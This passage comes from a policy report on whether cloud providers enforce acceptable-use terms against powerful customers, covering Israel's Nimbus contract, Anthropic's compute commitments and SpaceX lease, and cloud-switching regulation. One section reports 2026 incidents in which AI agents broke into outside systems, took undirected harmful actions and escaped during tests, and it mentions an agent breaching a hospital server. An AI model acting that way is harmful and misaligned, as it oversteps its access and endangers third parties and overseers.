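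Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to leave. One document describes the risk that a provider might decide "a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. Microsoft did roughly this four years later.

The contract also reportedly requires Google to alert Israel to secret court orders for its data through coded payments. If an Italian court ordered Google to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, Google would have to pay Israel 3,900 shekels within 24 hours, because Italy's dialling code is 39. If the order barred Google from revealing even the country, the payment would be 100,000 shekels. A court order is one of the few ways for an outsider to learn what a government keeps in a cloud, and a customer that learns of an order can move the rest of its data.

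The companies dispute parts of this account. Google denied involvement in anything illegal, and Amazon said it had no process for evading its duty to keep court orders confidential. Neither answered when asked whether it had ever used the payment code. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law was baseless, but would not discuss the contract's terms.

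On the ban, Google said that its terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern Nimbus and that nothing had changed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services* records that Google had told The Intercept the same thing earlier. Google declined to specify which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The Intercept reported in 2024 that Google and Israel had agreed on an "adjusted" set of policies for Nimbus, so Google's statement could be true even if those policies give it little power. Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent and cannot see their workloads.

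Some evidence of the ban predates the leak. *Project Nimbus*, a wiki article on the contract, cites a May 2021 report headlined "Israel Government says AWS and Google can't boycott Nimbus Project". According to the leaked documents, the ban applies even when Israel breaches the companies' own rules.

### Comparing the two

| | Microsoft and the Defence Ministry | Google, Amazon and Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
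| Detection | Journalists with leaked documents, then Microsoft's business records | Mostly journalists; Amazon says it cannot see workloads |
| Freedom to act | Standard terms, which Microsoft used to disable some services | Reportedly none over misuse, with heavy penalties |
| Customer's alternatives | Google and Amazon, already under contract | Each other, Microsoft on stricter terms, or Israel's own servers |
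| Known sanction | Partial suspension in September 2025 | None |

Neither arrangement gave the provider a reliable way to notice misuse, but they differed in what happened after misuse was discovered. Google and Amazon have also faced criticism from employees and investors, and the EFF wrote to both in late 2024 about the risks of Nimbus. It says that Amazon never answered and that Google repeatedly promised a reply but took no meaningful action. Amazon can still physically switch off a server, but the contract greatly raises the damages it would have to pay, which makes this kind of pressure less likely to work.

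Israel obtained these terms without an enormous budget, since the contract is worth about $170 million a year, shared between Google and Amazon, two of the world's largest companies. Israel's bargaining power came from having several bidders, and Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept the conditions. A tender of this kind rewards the providers that promise to enforce the least, and it can remove the threat of suspension years before any breach.

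The lenient contract also made the strict one less effective. When Microsoft disabled its services, Israel already had two other large suppliers that had reportedly promised never to do the same. If all three companies had kept Microsoft's terms, the military would have risked another suspension by moving to either of the others. It could still have bought its own servers. One source told +972 Magazine that this would have been much cheaper than Azure, but others said the army could not have stored so much data by itself.

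Israeli officials took the threat of losing service seriously enough to ban cutoffs in the Nimbus contract and to warn about them again in 2022. But the public evidence suggests that the threat changed how Israel bought cloud services more than how its army used them. Other governments that saw Microsoft's decision may ask for a similar ban in their next contract.

### How far two cases can be generalised

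The comparison covers one customer in one war, and the contracts differ in more than the right to suspend. Microsoft kept the recordings in Europe, where it feared legal trouble, while Google and Amazon built data centres for Nimbus in Israel. The Guardian also gave Microsoft a specific allegation about one unit's phone recordings. If journalists had published equally detailed evidence about a Nimbus customer, Google or Amazon might have found a quiet way to object. They might also have done nothing, even under ordinary terms. Semafor's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military unit from cloud services* reported that American technology companies had generally been reluctant to stop doing business with the Israeli military.

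Both cases became public through leaks, so they are no more representative than the suspensions of ordinary customers that reach the news. Nobody knows how often states comply with cloud providers' terms, because ministries that drop projects for fear of a refusal do so privately. The cases are also a poor guide to how providers enforce their terms against private customers, few of whom can classify their work or hold a tender in which the largest cloud companies compete to accept their conditions.

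## Filings and deals between providers and frontier AI labs

A frontier lab can't classify its work or pass its own laws, as a state can, but its business ties can make a cloud provider reluctant to punish it. The lab may owe the provider more than $100 billion, sell its models through the provider and have the provider as a shareholder. Outsiders learned a good deal about such ties in late 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and had to tell investors what it owed and whom it relied on. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October and amended it several times in November.

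### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The table shows Anthropic's commitments to five of its providers, using the amendment of 10 November.

| Provider | Commitment | Runs until | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Mostly none, except after a serious breach that goes uncorrected |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic may leave only if Amazon commits a material breach |
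| Microsoft | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | 2033 | Mostly none, as with Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | 2034 | Either side may already end a contract worth $34.9 billion of this |

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft grew by $9.1 billion in the two weeks before the amendment, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. A missed deadline for leasing a site gave Anthropic and Lambda the right to end their largest contract. Neither had given notice, and Anthropic said it did not currently intend to.

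Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less with Amazon than it promised, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the exception for serious, uncorrected breaches applies to the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts. A provider could therefore presumably end its contract if Anthropic broke an important term and didn't fix the breach.

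It is unclear whether a violation of the acceptable-use policy would be serious enough for Amazon to terminate its contract with Anthropic, or whether Anthropic would then still owe the rest of the $110 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus, which include financing agreements and a chip lease but no contract for cloud services. Whether Anthropic would still owe the money matters because a spending commitment strengthens the threat of termination only if the customer still has to pay it afterwards.

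Anthropic's total commitments were $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and some of the rest extends to 2045.

Even Anthropic's prospectus gives an incomplete list of suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared it with the filings of Anthropic's partners and counted eighteen ties, only four of which both sides named. Akamai has disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but the prospectus does not mention Akamai. Since a company's filings can omit a contract this large, a dispute over acceptable use could easily go unreported by both sides.

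### Who needs whom

Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it can supply. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and internal use.

Anthropic treats all its capacity as one shared pool, so if it lost a provider, it could move customers' requests to the remaining machines and cut back on training. Customers might notice little at first, but its next model would be late. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash in June, a figure quoted by the newsletter thezvi, but it still couldn't easily replace the lost capacity, because in a shortage there may be no cluster of the right size to rent.

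The providers also need Anthropic. Customers who bought Claude through AWS, Google Cloud and Azure accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report published by Hindustan Times. That share is about $7.8 billion. Anthropic's payments to sales partners, including the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If nearly all of that increase went to the three providers, they kept about a third of what their customers paid for Claude.

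This income makes a cut-off more expensive for the provider, as the theory predicted for a cloud that resells a lab's models. But each cloud sells only part of the 48%, and a customer who can't get Claude on one cloud can buy it on another or directly from Anthropic. A cloud that stopped doing business with Anthropic might therefore lose more sales than Anthropic would.

Amazon also owns about 9% of Anthropic, by Bloomberg's calculation. That stake would be worth roughly $90 billion at the top of the share sale's price range, which valued Anthropic at about $1.02 trillion. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing and the shares fell by a fifth, Amazon would lose $18 billion on paper. That is more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon for a year and a half of computing, assuming the payments are spread evenly over the contract.

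Amazon's stake in Anthropic can't exceed 12%, and it comes with no votes, board seat or right to observe board meetings. Most holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are business partners like Amazon. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of the same shares when Anthropic listed, and Microsoft agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion. The providers therefore have a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, but they can't use their shares to make Anthropic change its behaviour.

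Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) shows that each of the three has all four roles at once, while Nvidia invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips through other companies but does not sell a competing frontier model.

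Rivalry may already affect how much compute Anthropic can get. According to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), which relies on reports of a leaked draft prospectus, Anthropic has struggled to secure enough capacity because the big clouds increasingly see it as a competitor. This would be a refusal to supply for reasons unrelated to how Anthropic uses the machines. If one of these clouds suspended Anthropic for misuse, Anthropic could plausibly claim that the real reason was competition.

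### OpenAI and its suppliers

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said would not happen in 2026. Without a public prospectus, the best evidence of OpenAI's dependence on its suppliers comes from announcements and the suppliers' accounts.

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until January 2025. When OpenAI reorganised that October, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. The Wall Street Journal had reported a month earlier that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. In November 2025, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. The two companies enlarged it by $100 billion in February 2026, when Amazon also agreed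 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

OpenAI is now harder for any one provider to discipline because it can move some of its work elsewhere. Its providers have also come to rely on it. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the future revenue its commercial customers had contracted to pay. If Microsoft terminated OpenAI's contract, it would have to explain the loss of nearly half of that revenue to its shareholders.

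Oracle doesn't develop a frontier model of its own, so it has no rival to protect and less reason to invent a breach. A court may therefore believe Oracle more readily than any of OpenAI's other suppliers. But Oracle may also be the supplier least able to afford a dispute. It would struggle more than Microsoft to replace OpenAI, because $300 billion is much larger relative to its cloud business.

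### SpaceX and Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had seemed an unlikely supplier because in February it had bought xAI, which develops the Grok models. That month its chief executive, Elon Musk, also called Claude "misanthropic and evil" after Anthropic announced a funding round, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts.

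Musk said that month that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. No public contract text contains this condition, which resembles an acceptable-use sanction for unusually serious harm. SpaceX did not file its agreements with Anthropic, and they are not among the exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus. The condition may be in the unpublished text, or Musk may have been describing a power he would like to have.

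The companies have disclosed the terms on which either can leave, and these changed during the year.

| Filing | Anthropic's monthly payment | Earliest notice | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | After three months, about August 2026 | 90 days |
| SpaceX's quarterly report, August 2026 | Not given | After "a number of months" | 90 days |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | 90 days |

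Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the first version of the deal on 20 May, when SpaceX published a draft of its prospectus. A week later Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, he wanted to be able to take the machines back if SpaceX needed them.

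The SEC then asked SpaceX whether it should publish the agreements. A company must normally file a contract on which its business is "substantially dependent". *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX's answer of 1 June. SpaceX wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because advanced AI compute was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

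In terms of the earlier model, SpaceX was claiming that it could relet the capacity quickly (a short *R*) and would owe no damages (*D*). Losing a customer does little harm to a provider in this position. But SpaceX had a reason to make this claim, because it helped keep the contracts out of public view, and the company might have been less confident when talking to its bankers.

The claim has also become harder to believe as the deal has grown. One unnamed customer supplied about $5 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg reported in October that this customer was Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would lose $18.6 billion in rent if it took six months to find a new tenant. Few companies could take over that many chips at once. Google might be one, since Musk says it wants more capacity. It already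 pays SpaceX $920 million a month (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the two tenants together now bring in more than half of SpaceX's income. SpaceX's data centres will also outlast the contracts, as Cape Fear Advisors pointed out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, so SpaceX needs to keep them full for longer than Anthropic has agreed to stay.

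A sudden break would hurt Anthropic at least as much. The $3.1 billion a month is about twice what it spent on computing in an average month of the first half of 2026. Its minimum payments to Amazon and Google, if spread evenly, would be about $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion a month. Anthropic could therefore spend more with SpaceX than with any other supplier in 2027, even though either side can end their agreements far more easily than the contracts with the big cloud providers.

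AMD is due to deliver the first gigawatt of a new supply for Anthropic in the first half of 2027, close to the earliest exit dates in the SpaceX agreements, which are in about April and June of that year. If AMD delivers on time, Anthropic could do without at least part of SpaceX's capacity by then, and a threat from SpaceX would worry it less.

### The November exchange

On 8 November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that SpaceX could use the notice clause to raise its price. If data centres became scarce, SpaceX could end the agreements and offer Anthropic the same chips at two or three times the rent, and Anthropic would have little choice but to pay. He expected a shortage because newly elected Democratic governors might slow data-centre construction. Musk answered that the clause could also hurt SpaceX, whose revenue would fall if compute became plentiful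 and cheap. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports the exchange and adds that SpaceX's deals with Google and with Reflection AI, another AI developer, have similar exit terms.

Three days later an X user published what he said were notes from a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts. According to the notes, Anthropic would not keep renting from SpaceX beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen. Neither company confirmed the notes. IT之家's *马斯克回应 Anthropic“提前终止 SpaceX 算力租赁合作* mentions another reading, that Anthropic was only answering a hypothetical question about whether it would keep paying above-market rents if AI demand fell.

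Palihapitiya and Musk argued about prices, the analysts' notes concerned Anthropic's costs, and nobody in this exchange mentioned misuse. Musk said he was willing to take the machines back, which is some evidence that SpaceX could tolerate losing Anthropic as a customer, but a provider in a negotiation would say this whether or not it had another customer waiting.

### A right to leave is not a sanction

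The notice clause gives SpaceX a way to stop serving Anthropic, but it is too slow to be a good response to misuse. If SpaceX discovered on 1 December 2026 that Anthropic was using its machines for something dangerous, it could not give notice on the first agreement until January, and service would continue until about April. The second agreement would run until about the end of May at the earliest. To take misuse seriously, a provider needs to be able to cut off service within hours, as AWS's standard terms allow. SpaceX's agreements may contain a similar right, but the terms it has disclosed cover only termination with notice.

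Either side can use the clause, so Anthropic can leave a strict provider just as SpaceX can drop a careless customer. Much the same terms apply to Google and Reflection AI, which suggests that SpaceX wrote the clause to keep its options open with any customer.

SpaceX's right to end the deal on notice might still influence Anthropic's conduct. A provider that terminates for misuse may have to prove a breach, give the customer time to fix it and perhaps defend itself in court. SpaceX can end the deal on notice without proving anything and, by its own account, without paying damages. From January 2027 it could privately tell Anthropic to stop a particular project or expect a termination notice. Anthropic would have to take this seriously unless it had enough capacity elsewhere.

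Outsiders could not recognise such a threat if SpaceX carried it out. A notice in January could mean that SpaceX disapproved of Anthropic's conduct, wanted the chips for Grok or hoped to charge more. Musk has already said publicly that he might reclaim the compute because of Anthropic's conduct, which would give him a respectable explanation even if his real reason were Grok or price.

Moving the date from August 2026 to early 2027 weakened any threat the clause carries. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from about August. Instead, the two companies signed larger agreements with a longer guaranteed period, which gave Anthropic several months in which SpaceX could not simply end the deal, in return for a much higher rent. One would expect this from two companies that want more business with each other, but it leaves SpaceX less room to discipline Anthropic in the meantime.

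### Pressure from the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to lift limits on how the military could use Claude. The designation was a good test of whether outside pressure could make cloud providers drop a frontier lab, because the big cloud providers and SpaceX all do business with the American military.

The cloud providers kept serving Anthropic. Amazon and Anthropic made a new deal in April, and Anthropic then described AWS as its main provider for training. SpaceX signed its first agreement with Anthropic in May. Sales of Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds made up nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and Google's and Microsoft's contracts with Anthropic were still growing in November.

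This is good evidence that the providers valued Anthropic's business more than they feared the Pentagon's displeasure. It is weaker evidence of how they enforce acceptable-use terms, because the dispute concerned what the military could buy and on what terms, and Anthropic had not broken any provider's rules by refusing. A provider that supports a customer in a dispute with the government might still act if the same customer attacked somebody's computers.

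### The agent incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents (models that take actions on a computer by themselves) run by OpenAI, Anthropic and others entered outside systems. Standard cloud terms forbid breaking into other people's systems, so the incidents could test whether providers apply a clear rule to their largest customers.

The first of the 88 risks in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have taken harmful actions "that no user or third party directed", according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Hindustan Times reports that the prospectus also disclosed security failures involving four AI models and a month-long pause in training.

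Judging whether a provider was lenient requires knowing whose machines the agents were running on, when that provider found out, and what it then did. A lab that rents from five companies could have run a test on any of their machines, or on chips it leases directly. Amazon, for example, could not be blamed for failing to punish an agent that ran on SpaceX's machines. Until someone establishes who hosted each agent, the incidents can't count as evidence for or against a particular provider.

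The commercial record shows that Google, Microsoft and SpaceX did not end their relationships with Anthropic over the incidents. Google and Microsoft both had larger contracts with Anthropic in November than in October, and the SpaceX agreements grew until October. The three companies could have taken smaller steps that would not appear in the filings, such as stopping a few machines for a day or asking for a written explanation.

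If a provider let a lab off with a warning, that would not prove favouritism either. The software company in the earlier example, whose agent broke into a hospital's server, might also have kept its account if it had repaired the agent by Wednesday. A lab whose agent escapes during a test has usually been careless rather than malicious, and it has skilled staff who want to fix the fault. AWS's policy allows it to take this into account. If the lab also pauses its own training, it removes much of the danger that a suspension would address.

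Repeated incidents would better test whether providers treat labs and small customers alike. A small customer whose agents broke into other companies' systems three times in a year would probably lose its account under AWS's rule on repeat offenders. If a lab did the same and kept its cluster each time, the provider would find it harder to explain the difference by the lab's good intentions. Making this comparison would require the providers' records as well as the labs' own reports.

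Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, which offers a clue to how enforcement works at this scale. On its revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, that would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Mint thinks these customers probably included other AI labs training their models on Claude's answers.

Anthropic had good reason to stop these customers, especially any who were training rival models, and it can see more of what its customers do than a company that only rents out machines, but it still collected a substantial sum from them. It may have banned many of them later, or identified the violations only when it reviewed the year. Either way, the estimate suggests that large-scale misuse can continue for months even when the seller wants to stop it. A compute provider that sees less of its customers'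 activity and has weaker reasons to act will probably miss more of the misuse.

Two customers brought in about a fifth of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, according to dpa-AFX. If one of them broke Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic would have to choose between enforcing the policy and protecting its revenue, as Amazon would if Anthropic broke Amazon's terms.

### Do shared interests disarm providers?

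A provider that owns part of a lab, sells its models and expects decades of rent from it could lose a lot by punishing the lab. Heim and colleagues feared that such a provider might help a lab file false reports. The filings show how much their interests now overlap. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites a warning from the International Monetary Fund that a disappointing AI industry could bring falling share prices, unpaid debts and revenue shortfalls at the same time. A provider could suffer the same three losses if it cut off its largest customer.

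The damage might also reach other companies. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once fully delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue as of mid-2026. Anthropic must grow quickly to pay for them. If Amazon suspended it long enough to delay a new model, Google and Broadcom might worry about being paid. Because both are partners or competitors of Amazon, Amazon would have to expect complaints, and perhaps lawsuits, from companies that had nothing to do with the breach.

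Others would argue that companies with so much shared business don't need public sanctions, because they can settle problems privately. The manufacturers in Macaulay's study rarely mentioned their contracts, let alone went to court. Anthropic and its suppliers negotiate often. It signed or amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026, and Amazon releases its promised financing in instalments of $5 billion. A supplier could ask about an incident before signing an agreement or releasing an instalment, and a lab that is always short of compute would have good reason to give a satisfactory answer.

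However, the published conditions don't show suppliers using this influence to shape labs' conduct. Amazon pays each instalment when Anthropic reaches a target for computing capacity, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Both conditions reward growth. A lab that slowed down to investigate its agents might reach its targets and receive the money later, so these terms could discourage caution.

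Broadcom's financing shows that a deal of this size can include a mild penalty. Broadcom lends Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover rent on chips, normally at 9% interest, but new notes carry 13% during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic drew the whole sum during such a period, the extra four points would cost it about $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom would not have to stop any machines or lose its customer. The penalty protects a lender, and nothing published suggests that it covers misuse, but a cloud contract could include a similar penalty for violations of its acceptable-use policy. That would fit the theory's finding that a smaller penalty can deter better than a threat nobody believes.

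Owning shares in a lab can also give a provider a reason to care about the lab's conduct. If Claude caused a disaster, Amazon's $90 billion stake and its contract with Anthropic could both lose much of their value. Amazon would therefore want Anthropic to fix dangerous faults, but quietly, because a public suspension could hurt the shares as much as the fault itself. A supplier without shares, such as Oracle with OpenAI, has less to gain from protecting the lab's reputation, though it still needs the lab's payments.

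This makes private pressure more plausible for small measures than for large ones. Amazon would lose almost nothing by demanding that Anthropic shut down one unsafe test, and Anthropic would lose little by agreeing. Termination would hurt both companies so much that neither is likely to take the threat seriously. Private pressure is weakest against a very profitable breach that the lab doesn't want to stop. A polite request would not be enough, and the provider might have no stronger measure it was willing to use.

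The public record can't yet show how often private pressure works. Outsiders would see growing contracts and no suspensions whether suppliers were privately correcting labs or never raising the subject. Competition authorities have already taken an interest in Anthropic's ties to cloud providers, which could make both sides even more reluctant to put such conversations in writing. A provider that told a rival which projects to stop, whatever its reasons, would give those authorities something to investigate.

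## Market data on switching and replacement

Competition authorities have also studied how hard it is for customers to leave a cloud provider. This matters to enforcement because how much a customer loses when a provider cuts it off depends largely on the cost and time needed to move. The most detailed study is by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well.

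The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) reports that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, compared with 5% to 10% for Google. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year.

### How often customers switch

*Appendix H* describes how the CMA measured switching. AWS, Microsoft and Google each supplied a list of customers who spent more than $1,000 a year. The CMA identified customers whose spending with one provider fell by 85% from one year to the next, then looked for them on the other lists. It counted a customer as switching only if its spending elsewhere rose by at least 60% of the amount it had cut. For example, a customer that cut its Microsoft bill by $10,000 had to spend at least $6,000 more with AWS or Google to be counted.

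| Year | Customers who switched | All customers | Share of customers | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 36,310 | 0.11% | 0.008% |
| 2021 | 38 | 42,325 | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 2022 | 41 | 47,031 | 0.09% | 0.13% |

Most customers who switched were small. In 2020 they moved an average of about $7,400, while the average customer on the lists spent about $103,000. In 2022 the average amount moved rose to $221,000, more than the average customer's bill, so a few large customers probably accounted for most of the money moved that year.

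The CMA believes these figures are too low and treats them only as order-of-magnitude estimates. They leave out moves to or from smaller providers such as Oracle, customers whose names differ slightly between lists, and moves that take more than a year, as a large customer's probably would. The data end before the rush for AI chips, so they describe websites and business software much better than AI labs.

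Many customers told the CMA that the costs of moving currently outweigh the benefits. A low switching rate alone doesn't prove that switching is expensive, because satisfied customers also stay. Eviction forces a customer to bear the costs of moving, so the threat of it should give ordinary customers some reason to follow the provider's terms.

If few customers leave rival providers, a provider that evicts a customer must relet the machines mostly to new customers or to its existing ones that are growing. British spending on cloud services has grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. At that rate, growth would replace the revenue from a customer who brings in 1% of a provider's total in about two weeks, and from one who brings in 20% in about ten months. This assumes that the new business can use the same machines, which is reasonable for ordinary servers.

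### Why customers stay

Cloud companies have traditionally charged customers egress fees for sending data out of their systems. To judge the effect of these fees, the CMA calculated what each British customer would have paid to move all its data once at list prices, because actual payments would not show the effect on customers who stayed with their provider to avoid the fees. In the CMA's *Appendix M*, the average is no more than 5% of annual cloud spending if the customer spreads the cost over a three-year contract, and at most 5% to 10% if it pays everything in one year.

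Microsoft and AWS objected that many customers negotiate discounts, and that larger customers, who pay a smaller share of their spending, should count for more in the average. The CMA accepted that discounts would lower the estimates but wanted to know what customers of different sizes would pay. The smallest customers would pay the largest share, and a few customers with a lot of stored data would pay more than 10% a year for three years.

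Even the higher estimates are much smaller than the cost of an interruption. The software company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's server paid its provider $100,000 a month, so a fee of 10% of its annual bill would be $120,000. It lost $200,000 in sales a day during its ten-day suspension, or $2 million in total.

Technical obstacles to switching are probably larger than fees. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, and a customer's staff may know only one cloud. The CMA's *Appendix O* points out that customers surveyed about switching may not mention fees when another obstacle is bigger, although the fees could still have influenced them. OVHcloud, a French provider, also thinks the technical problems matter more. According to TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*, the company lists data in proprietary formats, applications that rely on one provider's services,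 and teams trained on a single cloud. OVHcloud has an interest in the subject because it wants to win customers from the American companies, but its list closely matches the CMA's.

Committed-spend discounts are widespread, and the CMA found that they influence where customers place their work. It also found that rivals can profitably compete against them, so it did not consider them harmful to competition in their current form. This finding is of little use for understanding enforcement, because a customer that has just lost its account for fraud can't expect the good price a rival may offer to attract a valued customer.

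### What the British regulator did next

The investigation ended by recommending that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the board accepted voluntary steps instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that both companies agreed to waive egress fees for British customers who switch. The waiver lasts at least 180 days, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft, and applies even if the customer moves only one service. Both also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and to charge no more than cost when a customer regularly moves data between clouds.

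Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation* notes that these commitments are not binding. But the companies promised to write the new fee terms into British customers' contracts, so a customer could presumably enforce them even if the regulator can't.

The CMA checked AWS's and Microsoft's progress in October. Both had dropped the fees and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026). The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and access rights across several clouds, and it did not rule out a full investigation. In November it sent developers a questionnaire about these access systems, Kubernetes (software for running applications across many machines) and how easily they could switch. Replies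 were due on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

### The EU Data Act

Cloud customers in the EU have a legal right to switch providers. The Data Act's switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025 to any provider with EU customers, wherever the provider is based (NORDIA Law, *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers*, 2026).

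A contract can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, and must help the customer and keep the service running during that time. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. These periods come from Mondaq's *The EU Data Act’s Switching Framework*. A technically complex move can take up to seven months, according to Mondaq's *Cloud Switching Under The EU Data Act*, so it could end nine months after the customer gives notice. The British fee waiver lasts a similar time, 180 days, which suggests that regulators expect large migrations to take about half a year.

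Cloud providers in the EU may charge customers the provider's own cost of a switch until 12 January 2027, when switching charges are banned. A customer who keeps using two clouds in parallel can still be charged the actual cost of transfers between them, according to Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January*. Providers may also charge a penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early if they disclosed it before the customer signed, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

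Lawyers have disagreed about whether the right to switch covers contracts signed before September 2025. DLA Piper says it does, whatever minimum term they contain, while Mondaq described the question as open. A pending amendment would exempt some older contracts, which makes sense only if the rules otherwise cover them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that these exemptions would not apply to infrastructure providers, the companies that rent out machines.

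The switching procedure suits a customer that chooses to leave, but it is less clear how it helps one whose account has already been suspended. AWS's standard terms do not promise access to data after a termination for breach, so a customer that expects to lose its account might give notice first and then claim the right to 30 days of continued service. The provider would presumably reply that the right to leave does not oblige it to keep running, for example, an agent that is attacking a hospital.

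Frontier labs will probably gain little from the Act. It covers services that a provider can supply and withdraw with "minimal management effort", and it excludes private clouds and services that need highly individual set-up, so it is unlikely to cover a cluster that a provider spends months building for one lab. Most frontier labs are also American and sign their largest contracts with American companies. The Act is more useful to a company in Lyon that rents a few dozen servers. A similar company in London may benefit less, because IBM's lower transfer price for EU customers does not extend to British ones, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*.

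### Moving AI work

An AI developer that switches cloud providers has to move its models and data, adapt its software and find new chips. These tasks take very different amounts of time.

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are quick to move. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. Copying them would take about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and cost $100 at an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte. To resume an unfinished training run, the developer also needs a record of the training process. That record is usually several times larger than the weights, but copying it would still take only hours.

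Training data can take longer. Copying 8,000 terabytes at 100 gigabits per second takes a little over a week and would cost $400,000 at the same assumed price. Unit 8200 reportedly moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of Microsoft's Dutch data centres within days, so the estimate is realistic for a customer that has good network connections and can still access its account.

Software is harder to move to a provider with different chips. Developers usually write AI models in general-purpose frameworks that can run on chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon, but the parts that do most of the calculation are often tuned to one kind of chip. Training runs also divide their work among thousands of chips in a way that depends on how the chips are connected. Engineers then have to regain the speed lost in the move and check that the model's answers are as good as before. Moving from Nvidia chips in one cloud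 to Nvidia chips in another avoids most of this work.

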